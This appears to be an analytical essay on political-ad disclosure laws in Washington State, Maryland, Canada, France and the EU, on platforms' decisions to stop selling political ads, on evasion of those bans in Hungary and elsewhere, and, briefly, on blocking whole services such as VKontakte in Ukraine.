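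Facebook shows most of its ads on its own services, so informing other publishers is a smaller problem for it, but it still has to work out which ads are political. Steven Weber, Meta's expert in the Washington case, pointed out that nearly 7,000 people filed for state, judicial and county office there in 2020, and that no database listed every candidate and ballot measure. A small race may produce only a handful of ads, too few to train a classifier on. The law also covers "indirect" appeals for support, and the head of the state's regulator said that an ad merely asking voters to phone their representatives was a grey area.

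### Washington State

Attorney General Bob Ferguson sued Google and Facebook in June 2018 for failing to keep these records since 2013. Eli Sanders, an editor at the Seattle newspaper The Stranger, had hand-delivered a request to both companies' local offices and received none of the required information, according to the Washington State Attorney General. Google announced within days that it would "pause" state and local election ads while it assessed the amended law, as Tom's Hardware's *Google, Facebook Accused Of Violating Washington Campaign Finance Laws* (2018) reports. Both companies settled that December, Google for $217,000 and Facebook for about $238,000. Facebook then stopped accepting such ads on 28 December.

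Neither ban stopped all sales. The Stranger examined campaign filings and found that Google sold $13,453 worth of ads to Washington campaigns in the six months after announcing its ban. Google had sold more than $360,000 worth in 2017, so the ban seems to have stopped most sales, although the two periods covered different races. A Google salesperson had emailed one of the buyers, legislative candidate Chad Magendanz, suggesting what to buy. Google said that advertisers who submitted such ads were breaking its policy and that it removed the ads it found.

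Facebook sold ads through a self-service page, and some got past its screening. Between 2019 and 2021, Sanders and two other people made 12 requests for records, one of them for every political ad shown in the state since 2016. Meta, as Facebook's parent company is now called, handed over much of the information but not all. Its public ad library gave prices and audience sizes only as ranges and left out street addresses, payment details and the exact audience targeted. The state sued again in April 2020.

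The trial judge counted violations by ad and by request. Two of the requesters had asked about 411 ads for which Meta gave incomplete information. The third requester's demand covered the same ads, so the judge counted them again:

- 411 ads × 2 = 822 violations
- 822 × $10,000 = $8.22 million
- $8.22 million × 3, because the violations were intentional = $24.66 million

Tripled legal costs brought the total judgment against Facebook to $35.2 million. When an appeals court upheld the judgment in December 2024, the Washington State Attorney General said the penalty also carries 12 percent annual interest, or about $3 million a year. The Washington Public Disclosure Commission believes the penalty is the largest in a campaign finance case in American history (*Washington state Supreme Court affirms $25M judgment against Facebook*, 2026).

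At least 157 of the 411 ads came from the first half of 2021, more than two years after Facebook officially left the market. Each ad counted as two violations and the penalties were tripled, so those 157 ads alone cost Meta $9.4 million. State campaigns had reported paying Facebook $5.1 million for advertising in the decade before the ban.

The state Supreme Court ruled on 18 June 2026 and split into three groups of three justices:

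| | Did the law violate Meta's free speech? | How to count violations | Was the fine excessive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead opinion | No | Each ad, each time someone requests it | No |
| Partial dissent | No | Each ad once | No |
| Dissent | Undecided, needs a trial of the facts | Each ad, each time someone requests it | Yes |

Six justices found Meta liable, six accepted the method used to count 822 violations, and six thought the fine constitutional. But only the three who signed the lead opinion held all three views. So no majority voted to affirm the penalty, which stands only because the court was divided.

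The justices disagreed most sharply about the ad ban itself. The lead opinion called it "self-imposed" and held that the law exists to make elections transparent, not to produce more political ads. The dissent replied that if a law leads a platform to close a channel for political speech, that is evidence that the law is a poor fit for its purpose, even if the platform could have complied. The dissent is more persuasive on this point, because a voter learns nothing about the funding of an ad that the platform refused, and the candidate has to reach voters some other way. But whether the law was at fault depends on how burdensome compliance would have been.

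On 13 November 2026 Meta asked the US Supreme Court to hear the case, arguing in its *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2026) that the law makes it "financially irrational" for platforms to carry political ads. The Court had not said whether it would take the case when The Seattle Focal's *Meta Asks U.S. Supreme Court to Strike Down Washington Campaign Finance Law* (2026) reported on the petition four days later. In the meantime, a state judge has suspended the order requiring Meta to comply fully, according to Law360's *Meta Wins Stay Of Wash. Ad Case Amid High Court Cert. Bid*.

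### Maryland

Meta's best argument for a hearing is that another court reached the opposite result in a case over a Maryland law. Maryland passed the law in May 2018 with Russian interference in mind. It required websites with at least 100,000 monthly visitors to publish the buyer and price of a political ad within 48 hours, and to keep further records, including the ad's audience, for state inspectors. Google said it would stop carrying political ads in the state. The Washington Post and other news publishers sued.

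In December 2019 a federal appeals court upheld an order that stopped Maryland from enforcing these duties against the publishers. The Fourth Circuit's *The Washington Post v. David McManus, Jr* (2019) covers only the news outlets that sued and does not rule on social media, but its reasoning applies more widely. Candidates will put up with paperwork in order to speak because they want to win, but a website can sell its space to other advertisers, so the same paperwork may lead it to drop political ads.

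The Maryland law was also badly suited to catching covert foreign ads. A platform's duties began only when the buyer told it that the ad was political and supplied the details. An honest local candidate would do that, but a Russian agent posing as an American would have good reason not to.

### Canada

Canada's Elections Modernization Act applied to any site or app that sold political advertising and had enough traffic, roughly 500 English-language and 540 French-language websites. Each had to keep its own registry, with a copy of every political ad and the name of the person who authorised it, and add each ad on the day it appeared.

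Google announced that it would refuse these ads for the 2019 election. When a parliamentary committee asked why it would not comply, Colin McKay of Google Canada answered that the company had made the decision "specifically" to comply. This is legally correct, because the act regulated sites that ran political ads, and a site without any had nothing to register.

Google gave the Canadian House of Commons committee several technical reasons for its decision to stop selling political ads. The duty to keep an ad registry fell on each website, but Google's systems placed ads on thousands of sites owned by others. An ad shown at 11:59 p.m. would have to be in the registry by midnight. The law also covered "issue ads", which take a position on something associated with a party or candidate, so an ad about pipelines could become political in the middle of a campaign. Parliament had added the platform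 rules after the committee's witness list had closed, and Google said it had only a few months to rebuild its systems.

The MP Nathaniel Erskine-Smith objected that Facebook had managed to comply and that Google had earned billions in a single quarter. He complained that Google did not take Canada seriously because the country was too small, and he could not get a clear promise that the company would accept political ads at the next election.

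Other sites made the same choice with less publicity. Milénio Stadium's *Most of Canada's top websites won't post federal election ads this year* (2019), which reprints a CBC News survey, reports that only three of the country's 20 busiest sites were preparing a registry: Facebook, Instagram and the public broadcaster's CBC.ca. The classified ads site Kijiji refused political ads, and Microsoft stopped them worldwide, citing changing regulation in many countries.

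Not all of the 17 others withdrew. Two were banks that sold no advertising space to outsiders. Amazon's policy already excluded political ads, Reddit took them only in the United States, and Twitter and Yahoo had not decided. The law probably changed the behaviour of only a few sites, but Google was by far the largest of them.

### France

The French law of December 2018 created an urgent court procedure that candidates have hardly used. It also required platforms to publish who paid for a political ad and how much. Twitter responded by banning all issue advertising aimed at France. In April 2019 it applied the ban to the French government, which wanted to pay for tweets encouraging people to register to vote in the European elections.

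Those tweets clearly came from the French government. According to the BBC's *Twitter blocks French government with its own fake news law*, the government's information service told AFP that Twitter did not know how to build the database and had therefore cut off everything that looked like a campaign. Officials also suspected that Twitter wanted to reopen the discussion about the law. After a public outcry and meetings with officials, Twitter gave way on 4 April and decided to allow campaigns that encourage voting (The National, *Twitter backs down after banning French government messages*, 2019).

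The law had not changed in those few days, so Twitter had been refusing ads it could have accepted. This suggests that it drew its ban more widely than necessary to avoid difficult decisions. The ban blocked lawful voter information, much as a deletion law can lead platforms to remove lawful comments.

### The European Union

The TTPA goes beyond disclosure. A political ad must carry a label and a notice that names the sponsor, the amount paid, the election concerned and any targeting. Advertisers may use personal data to target people online only if those people provided the data themselves and consented to its use for political advertising. They may not profile people by sensitive traits such as religion or ethnicity. In the three months before a vote, sponsors from outside the EU may not buy political ads. Fines can reach 6 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

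Google announced in November 2024, eleven months before the regulation fully applied, that it would stop selling political ads in the EU. It objected that the definition of political advertising could cover ads on a huge range of issues, that there was no reliable data on local elections in the 27 member countries, and that technical guidance might arrive only months before the deadline.

Meta announced in July 2025 that it would also stop selling political, electoral and social issue ads in the EU, and it stopped delivering them on 6 October. In *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025), it objected mainly to the limits on targeting. Meta said it could either build a product that advertisers would not want and regulators might not accept, or stop selling the ads. Politicians can still post without paying.

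Meta had required identity checks and a "paid for by" line on political ads since 2018, and published spending in its ad library, so naming the sponsor was not the obstacle. Its decision to stop selling these ads in the EU is therefore poor evidence about disclosure alone, and better evidence about a law that combines disclosure with limits on the product.

The European Commission's *Implementation dialogue on the application of the Political Advertising Regulation* (2026) announced a meeting on 4 November at which Commissioner Michael McGrath would review early experience with the regulation and look for ways to make compliance easier.

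### When leaving is cheaper

A platform that cared only about money would stop selling political ads if compliance costs and expected fines for mistakes exceeded the profit on those ads plus the cost of a ban. A ban has a cost because the platform must still enforce it and may be fined for ads that slip through.

In Washington, for example, campaigns reported paying Facebook $5.1 million over ten years, an average of $510,000 a year, or $2.04 million over four years. The assumed profit is 40 percent of this, before any cost of compliance. The state's expert estimated that adding a Washington section to the ad library would cost about $200,000. Meta insisted that staff would also have to review ads continuously but never estimated the cost, so the second column includes an assumed $150,000 a year for it.

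| Over four years | State's estimate only | With review staff |
|---|---|---|
| Profit on political ads | $816,000 | $816,000 |
| Changes to the ad library | −$200,000 | −$200,000 |
| Staff to review ads and answer requests | $0 | −$600,000 |
| Left before fines | $616,000 | $16,000 |
| Violations at $10,000 that would turn this into a loss | 62 | 2 |

The judge counted 822 mistakes. By the state's figures, Facebook could make 61 in four years and still profit, but with the cost of a small review team, two would produce a loss. If a court found the mistakes intentional, 21 would wipe out the profit even without that cost.

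The revenue figure is rough. Spending on Facebook grew during the decade, so recent years were worth more than the average, and the total probably misses ads that consultants bought for campaigns. The 40 percent is only an assumption. But no plausible adjustment makes the sum important to a company of Facebook's size, so it could have either complied at a loss or stopped selling political ads with little effect on its finances.

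The example also omits the effect on other states. If Facebook builds a special system for Washington, other states may each ask for one with different fields and deadlines, and refusing Washington discourages them. But adapting an existing system costs less than building a new one, and Meta had already made region-specific versions of its library for other countries.

The EU is a far larger market than Washington or Canada, so Erskine-Smith's explanation that the jurisdiction was too small doesn't apply there. But the maximum fine is also far larger, because it is 6 percent of worldwide turnover, regardless of political ad sales in the EU. Meta's 2024 revenue was about $165 billion, so its maximum fine would be nearly $10 billion. Even a very small chance of such a fine could outweigh the profit from political ads, which gives a company that isn't sure what the law requires a strong reason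 to stop selling them.

### Unworkable laws or pressure on lawmakers

The companies say the laws were unworkable, while their critics say the companies could have complied but stopped selling political ads to make lawmakers back down. The record partly supports both claims.

In Canada, Google had a good technical case for refusing political ads. The law placed a duty on each separate website, which conflicted with the way Google sold ads, and Google described the conflict in enough detail for others to check. Small sites also refused the ads, including a classified ads site that had little hope of forcing Parliament to change the law. Sonia Carreno, whose association represented online advertisers and publishers, said its members generally supported transparency but had too little time to prepare.

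Meta's case in Washington is weaker. The company admitted in court that it could comply and that it already collected the required data in the ordinary course of business. After more than two years of gathering evidence, it offered no estimate of the cost, and its expert said parts of the burden "probably are not subject to very precise quantification". The trial judge concluded that the company didn't want the public to "see how the sausage is made".

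The law professor Goldman (2025), in *Facebook Compelled to Comply With Washington Political Ad Transparency Law*, thinks the courts would have rejected any estimate of Meta's compliance costs because Meta is rich. He may be right, but a company that wants a court to weigh its costs ought to state them. His stronger point is that Facebook already voluntarily disclosed most of what the state wanted, yet the remaining gap was enough to make it stop selling political ads there and to produce a $35 million judgment. Lawmakers therefore can't assume that a legal duty will cost a company little because it already does something similar.

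There is no direct evidence that any company withdrew in order to change a law. French officials said Twitter had, but they were guessing, and Twitter came back without winning any change. Google's "pause" in Washington has lasted more than eight years, which seems too long for a bargaining tactic. Google seems more likely to have done the calculation above and not revisited it. Still, companies know, and say publicly, that a withdrawal hurts candidates, who write the laws. Pressure on lawmakers may therefore be a welcome side effect even where cost was the reason for withdrawing.

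### What the laws had in common

| Law | Demands on the platform that stood out | Companies that refused ads |
|---|---|---|
| Washington | Exact prices and audience data for anyone who asks, within two business days | Google, Facebook, Yahoo |
| Maryland | Buyer and price online within 48 hours | Google |
| Canada | A registry for each site, updated the same day, including issue ads | Google, Microsoft, Kijiji |
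| France | A public database of sponsors and amounts, including issue ads | Twitter, and Google for issue ads |
| EU | Consent for targeting, a broad definition of political ads, fines based on turnover | Google, Meta |

All five laws held the company selling the ad space responsible, not only the sponsor. Most also set short deadlines or used a definition that left platforms to guess which ads counted. Publishing sponsors' names did not by itself make companies stop selling political ads. Google built ad libraries for the United States, India and the EU in 2018 and 2019, when it could choose the definition, format and timing.

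Facebook's decisions are the most informative, because it faced three of the laws. It stopped selling political ads in Washington State, kept selling them in Canada a few months later, and stopped in the EU in 2025. Canada mostly required information that Facebook's ad library already contained. Washington required exact figures that the library didn't show, and the EU required a different way of targeting ads. This fits the idea that companies leave when a law requires them to change their systems, but three decisions by one company can't rule out other explanations. Facebook may also have stayed in Canada because it was a bigger market than Washington, or because the company wanted to repair its reputation after the Cambridge Analytica data scandal. The decision to stay may have been close, since Facebook's Canadian policy chief, Kevin Chan, said the company had seriously discussed a ban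 in Canada too.

More time to prepare would not necessarily have kept platforms selling political ads. The EU adopted its regulation in March 2024 and gave companies a year and a half to comply, several times as long as Google had in Canada. Eight months after the adoption, Google decided to stop selling political ads in the EU.

For covert campaigns, the ads that get past a ban matter more than the ones it stops. A platform that refuses political ads turns away candidates who declare them, but it has to detect sponsors who don't, such as an operator posing as a local community group. Facebook's Chan worried about these buyers even while preparing to comply in Canada. In Washington, hundreds of ordinary local ads got through the company's screening, even though most of the campaigns behind them had no reason to hide.

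## What replaced political ads after Meta and Google left the EU market

Google stopped selling political ads in the EU on 22 September 2025 and Meta on 6 October, days before the TTPA fully applied. As in Washington State, some ads kept running. The best evidence comes from Hungary, which elected a parliament on 12 April 2026. The governing party, Fidesz, had spent more on social media ads in the 2024 European election campaign than any other party in the Union, so it probably had the most to lose from the bans. In the first nine months of 2025, advertisers affiliated with the Hungarian government accounted for 87 percent of the HUF 4.1 billion (about €10.6 million) spent on political ads on Google and Meta, according to Krekó and Molnár in *The Houdini Ads*.

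Krekó and Molnár work at Political Capital, a Budapest research institute that checked the platforms' ad libraries before and during the campaign. They found that parties, politicians and government-linked groups largely disappeared from the lists of declared political ads, and that the total volume fell. But some of these advertisers kept buying ads without declaring them as political, and the platforms let many through.

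### Undeclared ads in Hungary

Three new Facebook pages that looked like lifestyle, infotainment or regional news outlets promoted short videos of Bence Tuzson, Hungary's justice minister, while he was standing for parliament in Pest 5, a constituency in the county around Budapest. The pages ran 1,257 ads in three and a half months, and Meta classed 45 of them as political, according to *Hungary's Online Political Advertising Market in Transition* (2026) by Liberties, a Berlin-based civil liberties group that compiled the Hungarian findings for the European Commission.

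Another page, "Not Our War", published only AI-generated videos about the dangers of war and aimed its ads at five towns in Tuzson's constituency. It had a few hundred followers, but several videos reached hundreds of thousands of people because somebody paid to promote them. Nobody has publicly identified who ran it.

The main counts for Meta's services are:

| Advertiser | Period | Ads | Meta's response |
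|---|---|---|---|
| Three pages promoting Tuzson | 9 October 2025 to 26 January 2026 | 1,257 | Classed 45 (4%) as political |
| 20 pages affiliated with Fidesz | 1 January to 11 February 2026 | 456 | Classed 31% as political by 13 February and 71% by 16 February |
| "Not Our War" | Up to mid-February 2026 | 129 | Removed 15, reportedly for violent images |
| National Resistance Movement (NEM), a pro-government group | 6 October 2025 to late March 2026 | 183 | Classed 84% as political, many after they had reached a large audience |
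| Kutyakalandok, a page with AI-generated videos | 20 February to 10 April 2026 | 121 | Classed all as political |

These percentages depend on when the ads were checked. In the second row, Meta reclassified about 180 ads in three days, some of which had run for a long time. Publicity may have prompted the review, as the Hungarian fact-checking site Lakmusz had reported on 10 February that Meta was missing ads from Fidesz candidates. SeeCheck's *The Consequences of Meta's Political Ad Ban* reports that 14 of the party's 106 constituency candidates placed 181 ads in January, of which Meta had caught 19. Lakmusz listed four candidates who together accounted for 122 ads.

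The ads that stayed up typically avoided party slogans and promoted surveys, local events, government policies or the candidate as a person. Meta probably classed all of Kutyakalandok's ads as political because its videos were openly about the election.

In Hungary, the bans also favoured Fidesz, which ignored them. Political Capital checked the pages of 407 politicians and organisations linked to Fidesz and two opposition parties, Tisza and the Democratic Coalition. Between 1 January and 11 February, the Fidesz pages ran 456 ads, the Democratic Coalition ran one, and Tisza, the main challenger, ran none.

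Liberties concludes that removing formal political advertising did not reduce online attempts to influence voters. Nobody has measured all such attempts, but paid advertising probably fell a great deal. Before the bans, government-affiliated advertisers spent about HUF 396 million a month (87 percent of 4.1 billion over nine months). NEM spent at least HUF 73 million in nearly six months, or about 13 million a month, so it would take some thirty advertisers of its size to match the old total. Others certainly advertised too, since two recruitment networks built by Fidesz ran more than 4,000 ads on Meta after the ban, but Meta publishes no spending figures for ads it hasn't classed as political.

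Some political ads still ran, and they reached a large audience. Between October and mid-February, NEM ran 94 ads for nine AI-generated videos, one of which showed the opposition leader Péter Magyar in a straitjacket, speaking incoherently. The four most popular videos received 28, 17, 10 and 10 million views, while comparable videos without advertising received between 14,000 and 57,000. Hungary has fewer than 10 million people, so the largest totals include repeat views. In the first weeks, about 3.5 million users viewed NEM's videos over 30 million times, an average of eight or nine views each. By mid-February Meta had labelled 89 of the 94 ads as political, but NEM had already spent at least HUF 56 million (about €148,000) on the ads. The labels let researchers see how much NEM had spent, but they came after people had already seen the videos.

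### Why removing single ads did not stop campaigns

The clearest case is the page Kutyakalandok ("dog adventures"), which imitated the style of opposition parties and used AI-generated videos to promote two small parties' candidates against the Tisza candidate in Pest 5. Both parties denied any connection. The page may have been meant to split the opposition vote.

Alliance4Europe's *The Enforcement Gap* (2026), written with Political Capital, traces the page's 121 ads through Meta's public ad library. The ads promoted only five videos. In 96 percent of the cases observed, the operators reposted identical content on the day the previous ad ended or the day after. At the peak, 17 ads for the same video ran at once. The campaign stayed online almost continuously for 50 days, although Meta classified every ad as political and removed individual ones.

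Meta reviewed each relaunch as a new ad, with a new number and no history. Suppose the company removes every ad 20 hours after it starts, and the operator uploads the same video again 4 hours later. Meta's removal rate is 100 percent, but the video is online for 20 hours out of every 24. If the operator runs two such ads, started 12 hours apart, the video is never offline. Meta reportedly removed Hungarian ads in under a day on average, and in one to two hours on election day, but that speed alone would not have been enough to keep a relaunched video offline.

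To stop the campaign, Meta would have had to match identical videos, limit the page or ban whoever was paying. Alliance4Europe found almost no sign that it did any of these. A campaign that Meta removed could continue from a page created overnight. NEM also made small changes to removed ads and resubmitted them. Meta once classed 21 of 30 nearly identical versions of a video as political and the other nine as not.

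Banning accounts would also have had limits. A Facebook profile created on 30 March 2026 under the name "Spingler Károly", with a picture of a Russian businessman, placed at least 34 ads within days for about €5,000. Liberties reports that at least 6.8 million users saw the ads before Meta removed many of them. That would be most of Hungary's population, so the figure may count people more than once if they saw several ads. Because the profile was new, it had no record of offences that could have triggered a ban. Checking the advertiser's identity before the first ad ran would have been more useful.

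It would have been simpler for Meta to block known politicians' pages from advertising. Many Hungarian candidates had verified their identity with the company under the old system, and the English version of its policy prohibits any ad by, on behalf of or about a candidate. Liberties notes that the Hungarian version can be read as also requiring an intention to influence the election, which matches what Meta enforced. The difference could be due to poor translation. But the narrower rule requires a judgement about every ad, and candidates could get around it by making each ad look like local news.

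Google did worse than Meta in the only direct test. Political Capital reported 15 ads to Google with substantially the same content as material Meta had already removed. Google removed none of them and sent no written reply. The sample is small, but these were unusually easy cases because Meta had already judged the content.

### A smaller public record

Before autumn 2025, Meta and Google each had an archive of political ads that researchers could search. Google then closed its archive. Political Capital found that Google had also moved 60 to 70 percent of the previous year's ads by major Hungarian parties into categories such as "Finance" and "Home & Garden". The news site Telex noticed that ads still running after the ban later appeared in Google's records as having ended on 22 September, and Liberties' *Hungary's Online Political Advertising Market in Transition* (2025) confirmed this.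 Google may have given every campaign the same end date automatically, but its records now wrongly show the ban as fully effective.

Google also deletes the ads it removes for breaking its rules, so a researcher has to find them while they are running. The researcher also has to know the advertiser already, because Google's remaining database has no keyword search.

Meta merged its political archive into its general ad library. The library keeps ads that broke the rules visible behind a warning, which allowed Alliance4Europe to reconstruct the Kutyakalandok campaign. But it doesn't show when Meta classed an ad as political, whether an ad was removed or simply expired, or who runs a page. Sponsors who avoid the political label also avoid disclosing their spending and audience. That was true under the old system too, but it also recorded the advertisers who labeled their ads honestly, and they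 have now left.

The gaps limit what anyone can conclude about Hungary. The agreement between Liberties and Alliance4Europe is not independent confirmation, because Liberties drew on Political Capital, as well as Lakmusz and the news sites Telex, 444 and HVG, and Alliance4Europe's co-authors include Political Capital staff. Most of their evidence concerns Facebook, where Hungarian campaigns were most active and the library was still usable. They found no comparable evasion on YouTube, but Google's deletions would have hidden it.

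TikTok, which has long banned political ads, was not much easier to check. Liberties searched its ad library for 2026 and got 29 results for "Fidesz" and none for the prime minister, Viktor Orbán, or for Magyar. Changing the search dates altered the results in ways that made no sense. Journalists documented one paid political promotion on TikTok, which ran through the account of an association founded by a Fidesz candidate and reached over 200,000 users. Researchers also reported a network of 105 accounts that seemed to be acting together. TikTok quickly replied that it had found no violations, but did not explain how it had checked.

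An EU-wide archive is supposed to replace the lost records. Its pilot version opened on 12 October 2026, a year after the regulation fully applied, and publishers may use it voluntarily. Use will become mandatory once the Commission officially launches the archive, but The Brussels Times' *New EU political ad repository targets transparency after regulation takes effect* (2026) reports that no launch date has been published. Liberties wants the archive to include ads that platforms reject or remove, as it would otherwise omit the ads described here.

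### Influencers and the missing regulator

Krekó and Molnár say that pro-government groups also invested in loyal influencers. 444 reported that several of them travelled with the prime minister to a European Council meeting in December 2025 and published many posts echoing the government's priorities.

The TTPA covers political advertising that is normally provided for payment, so an influencer's unpaid post counts as ordinary political speech. The regulation does apply when a party pays an influencer, but in *Challenges of implementation of the regulation on political advertising*, a briefing for the European Parliament, Bressanelli and Bernardi (2026) say it is uncertain how influencers should be classified and which duties they have. Liberties argues that even influencers who admit being paid would not have to file their posts in the EU archive, because they count as small businesses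 and the platform receives no money for showing the posts. It is also unclear whether a free flight with the prime minister counts as payment.

Paying influencers is attractive to covert sponsors because the payment is private, the platform has no transaction to record, and readers see a person they already follow. The practice is also hard to study, and none of the Hungarian monitors estimated how many posts sponsors paid for.

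Even clear violations by advertisers went unpunished because Hungary had no body responsible for punishing them. The media policy group Mérték Media Monitor asked the Ministry of Justice which body would enforce the regulation and what the penalties were. In a reply that Mérték published on 28 January 2026, the ministry said it "does not process data" on these matters. Liberties takes this to mean that Hungary had named no authority and set no penalties, and it reported in April that this was still the case during the official campaign. The justice minister was Tuzson, whose campaign benefited from the 1,257 ads. The regulation binds advertisers in all 27 countries, but each government appoints its own enforcer, even when its own party is the main advertiser.

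### Germany, the Netherlands and Ireland

Official campaigns in Germany appear to have obeyed the bans. Before the September 2026 election in the state of Saxony-Anhalt, all parties' digital ad spend and reach were effectively zero, according to *The AfD are the biggest winners of the EU's political ad regulation* (2026) by Who Targets Me, a group that tracks online political ads. The group found a few hundred ads mentioning the AfD, the CDU or the SPD that had got past Meta over several months, but few people saw them and very few came from official campaigns.

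This is evidence against treating Hungary as typical. A party's willingness to break a platform's rules seems to matter as much as the platform's ability to enforce them. The German evidence is good on official campaigns but weak on hidden ones, because a count of ads that mention a party would miss a page like "Not Our War", which spread a party's message without naming it.

The Dutch result lies between the two. Researchers at the University of Amsterdam checked about 7,000 paid Dutch-language ads that ran on Facebook and Instagram from 1 January 2026, before the local elections of 18 March. More than 500 came from parties or candidates, and many stayed up for almost a week, according to Dutch News' *Meta's own ban on political advertising "is not working"*. These advertisers used their own names, so Meta could have found them without sophisticated detection.

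In Ireland, The Irish Times' *Politician advertisements continue on Meta despite ban introduced last year* (2026) reported in September that politicians' ads were still running. Meta rejects non-compliant ads when someone alerts it to them, which leaves journalists and rivals to find them. The Irish Times' *Online platforms did not remove disinformation posts during 2025 presidential election* (2026) reported that researchers flagged 85 ordinary posts as electoral disinformation. Instagram and TikTok acted on 13 of them, and the other platforms acted on none. The platforms may have disagreed with the researchers' judgement, but the figures suggest that a campaign faces little resistance if it moves from ads to ordinary posts.

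### Whether the change helped the AfD

Who Targets Me argues that the end of political ads shifted online campaigning in favour of the AfD and other far-right parties. Parties and other political actors in Germany spent around €14 million on ads on the major platforms in the three months before the federal election of February 2025. The AfD accounted for 2.75 percent of that, about €385,000. The Greens spent around ten times as much, and the CDU and SPD about five times as much each. When the ads stopped, the AfD lost less than its rivals and kept its free reach through posts and friendly influencers.

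The spending figures are reliable, but the rest of the argument is an inference. The AfD would gain votes from the loss of these ads only if the ads had been winning votes for its rivals and those rivals failed to find a substitute. No study has measured either for Germany since the bans. The AfD doubled its share of the vote in February 2025, when its opponents could still outspend it on ads, so it didn't need the ads to disappear to make that gain. The €14 million is about 17 cents per inhabitant, so a large effect is unlikely. A small one is possible and could matter in a close race.

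Researchers could test the claim with a difference-in-differences estimate comparing far-right parties in the EU with similar parties in European countries where Meta and Google still sell political ads. Because there are few elections and national politics differ greatly between countries, this comparison could detect only a large effect.

Hungary does not fit the general claim well. Its nationalist governing party had bought nearly all the ads, so an effective ban would have hurt it most. The party kept part of its advantage by evading the ban, while Tisza did not evade it. Which parties gain or lose from a withdrawal therefore depends on who relied on ads before it and who is willing to evade the ban afterwards, and these factors have different effects in Germany and Hungary.

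Who Targets Me's *How (and why) to fix political ads in the EU* predicts that politicians who are good at getting attention online will gain, while ordinary ones will lose because they can no longer pay to be seen. Regina Doherty, an Irish member of the European Parliament from the centre-right Fine Gael, similarly argues in Dublin People's *Doherty warns against European political ad ban* (2025) that Meta and Google's withdrawal risks silencing moderate voices. Both claims are predictions, and Doherty's party is among those that would lose if they are right.

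### Small parties, charities and newspapers

Smaller parties may have lost more than large ones, though nobody has measured this. Germany's Greens won fewer votes than the CDU or SPD but had spent about twice as much on ads as either. A party with little press coverage can use ads to reach people who don't already follow it. Without ads, it has to rely on its unpaid posts to reach them.

Meta's ban affects charities and campaign groups because it goes well beyond the regulation's definition of political advertising and covers ads on social issues such as health, immigration, crime and the environment. In Croatia, Meta at first approved none of the fact-checking site Faktograf's ads. The site later got its campaigns running again by changing its approach, but SeeCheck reports that Meta still rejected all its ads for articles about Donald Trump's threats toward Greenland. Faktograf therefore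 had trouble promoting its corrections while NEM was paying to show its straitjacket video to millions.

Publishers had similar problems. Campaigns for the French magazine *XXI* stopped abruptly, and Columbia Journalism Review reports that one flagged ad can paralyse a publisher's entire account. Meta did not escalate in this way against repeat offenders in Hungary, perhaps because they could open new accounts, whereas a publisher manages one account under its real name. According to NewsBrands Ireland, the newspapers' trade body, Irish publishers that use Google's system to fill ad space on their own sites can't use it for most political ads either. Google's decision therefore also affects sites that had not chosen to refuse political ads.

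The regulation imposes some burdens that would exist even if the platforms had stayed. It also applies to print and posters, so Irish politicians must label those too and add a QR code that leads to the transparency notice. The information must be kept for seven years. *Transparency rules around political advertising in Ireland* (WorldbyStorm, 2026) quotes an Irish Independent article reporting that many local councillors at training days in autumn 2026 said the paperwork would deter them from advertising. The Association of Irish Local Government worries about charity calendars, community programmes and billboards wishing hurling teams luck, which councillors help to pay for. These are fears about future behaviour, and nobody has yet published figures on lost donations. But a councillor's Christmas greeting in a local newsletter is very different from the hidden foreign campaigns that the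 regulation was meant to expose. Ireland has appointed three authorities to enforce the rules, and its electoral commission was still working out how they apply.

### The Commission's response

As of early December, the European Commission does not appear to have published the outcome of its 4 November 2026 review meeting, and it has not announced a change to the regulation. The meeting's main aim was to make compliance easier, which would help publishers and councillors. It would do less to reduce evasion, because NEM and the pages around Tuzson knew they were campaigning.

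The Brussels Times' *EU seeks input on ad data rules to fight scams and disinformation* (2026) reports that on the day of the meeting the Commission asked for evidence on how large platforms should run the ad libraries that the DSA requires. That could help with the lost records, since the DSA's library duty covers all ads, whether or not the platform calls them political. A standard requiring platforms to keep removed ads searchable and to record when and why they acted would have let Political Capital check Google and TikTok as closely as it checked Meta. Also in November, the Commission began consulting on new election guidelines under the DSA that take account of generative AI, according to the European Commission's *Commission invites views on draft revised election guidelines under Digital Services Act*. Under the existing guidelines, platforms that ban political ads should already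 enforce the ban effectively, but the guidelines are not binding, and in Hungary neither Meta nor Google did so.

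## Blocking whole services: Russian platforms and media, and X in Brazil

A government that blocks a whole service doesn't have to work out which posts are illegal, which statements are false or which ads are political. It also doesn't need the company's cooperation, which most other laws against manipulation depend on. But a block also removes all the lawful content on the service. Users can often get around it with a virtual private network (VPN), which routes their traffic through another country, though evidence from Ukraine and the EU suggests that most people don't make the effort.

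### Where a block takes effect

A government can order three kinds of company to restrict access. Internet providers can block a site for their customers. App stores can stop offering an app, although copies already on phones remain. Platforms can hide particular accounts from users in one country.

Internet providers in the EU usually block sites through the Domain Name System (DNS), a directory that translates a site's name into a numerical address. When a customer asks for a blocked site, the provider's directory returns no address. *Holding the line* (2025), an audit by the extremism research group Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), describes gaps in this method. Some phones, routers and apps use another company's directory by default, so users can bypass a block without knowing it exists. The owner of a blocked site can also open a copy at a new address.

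Vague orders also make blocking less complete. The EU names the media outlets it sanctions but does not publish their web addresses, so internet providers have no official list of sites to block. Ukraine's 2017 decree was even vaguer. Kyryliuk points out in *Should Ukraine Drop Sanctions against Russian Tech Companies?*, a brief for the American organisation Freedom House, that the decree addressed "internet providers", a term Ukrainian law does not use, and set no penalty. Most providers obeyed anyway, and in a later test 50 of 70 blocked more than half of the listed sites.

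### VKontakte in Ukraine

In May 2017, Ukrainian President Petro Poroshenko banned VKontakte (VK), a Russian social network similar to Facebook. Its owner counted 16 million users in Ukraine at the time, according to The Moscow Times (2017). DFRLab's *What’s Being Lost with Online Bans in the Donbas* (2017) cites an estimate that 78 percent of Ukrainian internet users had an account. Officials accused Russia of using the network to spread propaganda, collect Ukrainians' data and recruit agents.

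The best evidence on the ban comes from *Fighting Propaganda with Censorship*, by the political scientist Golovchenko. The ban did not apply in Crimea, which Russia had annexed in 2014, so Golovchenko compared users there with users living up to 50 kilometres north of its border, where the ban did apply. Before the ban, the number of posts had followed similar trends on both sides.

At least 90 percent of the users north of the border were still logging on a month or more after the ban, most likely through VPNs, which were legal. But they posted far less than before, according to a 2021 post on The Journal of Politics blog, which does not give the size of the drop. The drop was as large among pro-Russian users, who had the strongest political reason to resist the ban, as among pro-Ukrainian ones.

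The comparison probably understates the effect, because Crimeans with friends on the mainland also lost part of their audience and may have posted less as a result. It is less certain that people near the Crimean border behaved like those in Kyiv or Lviv.

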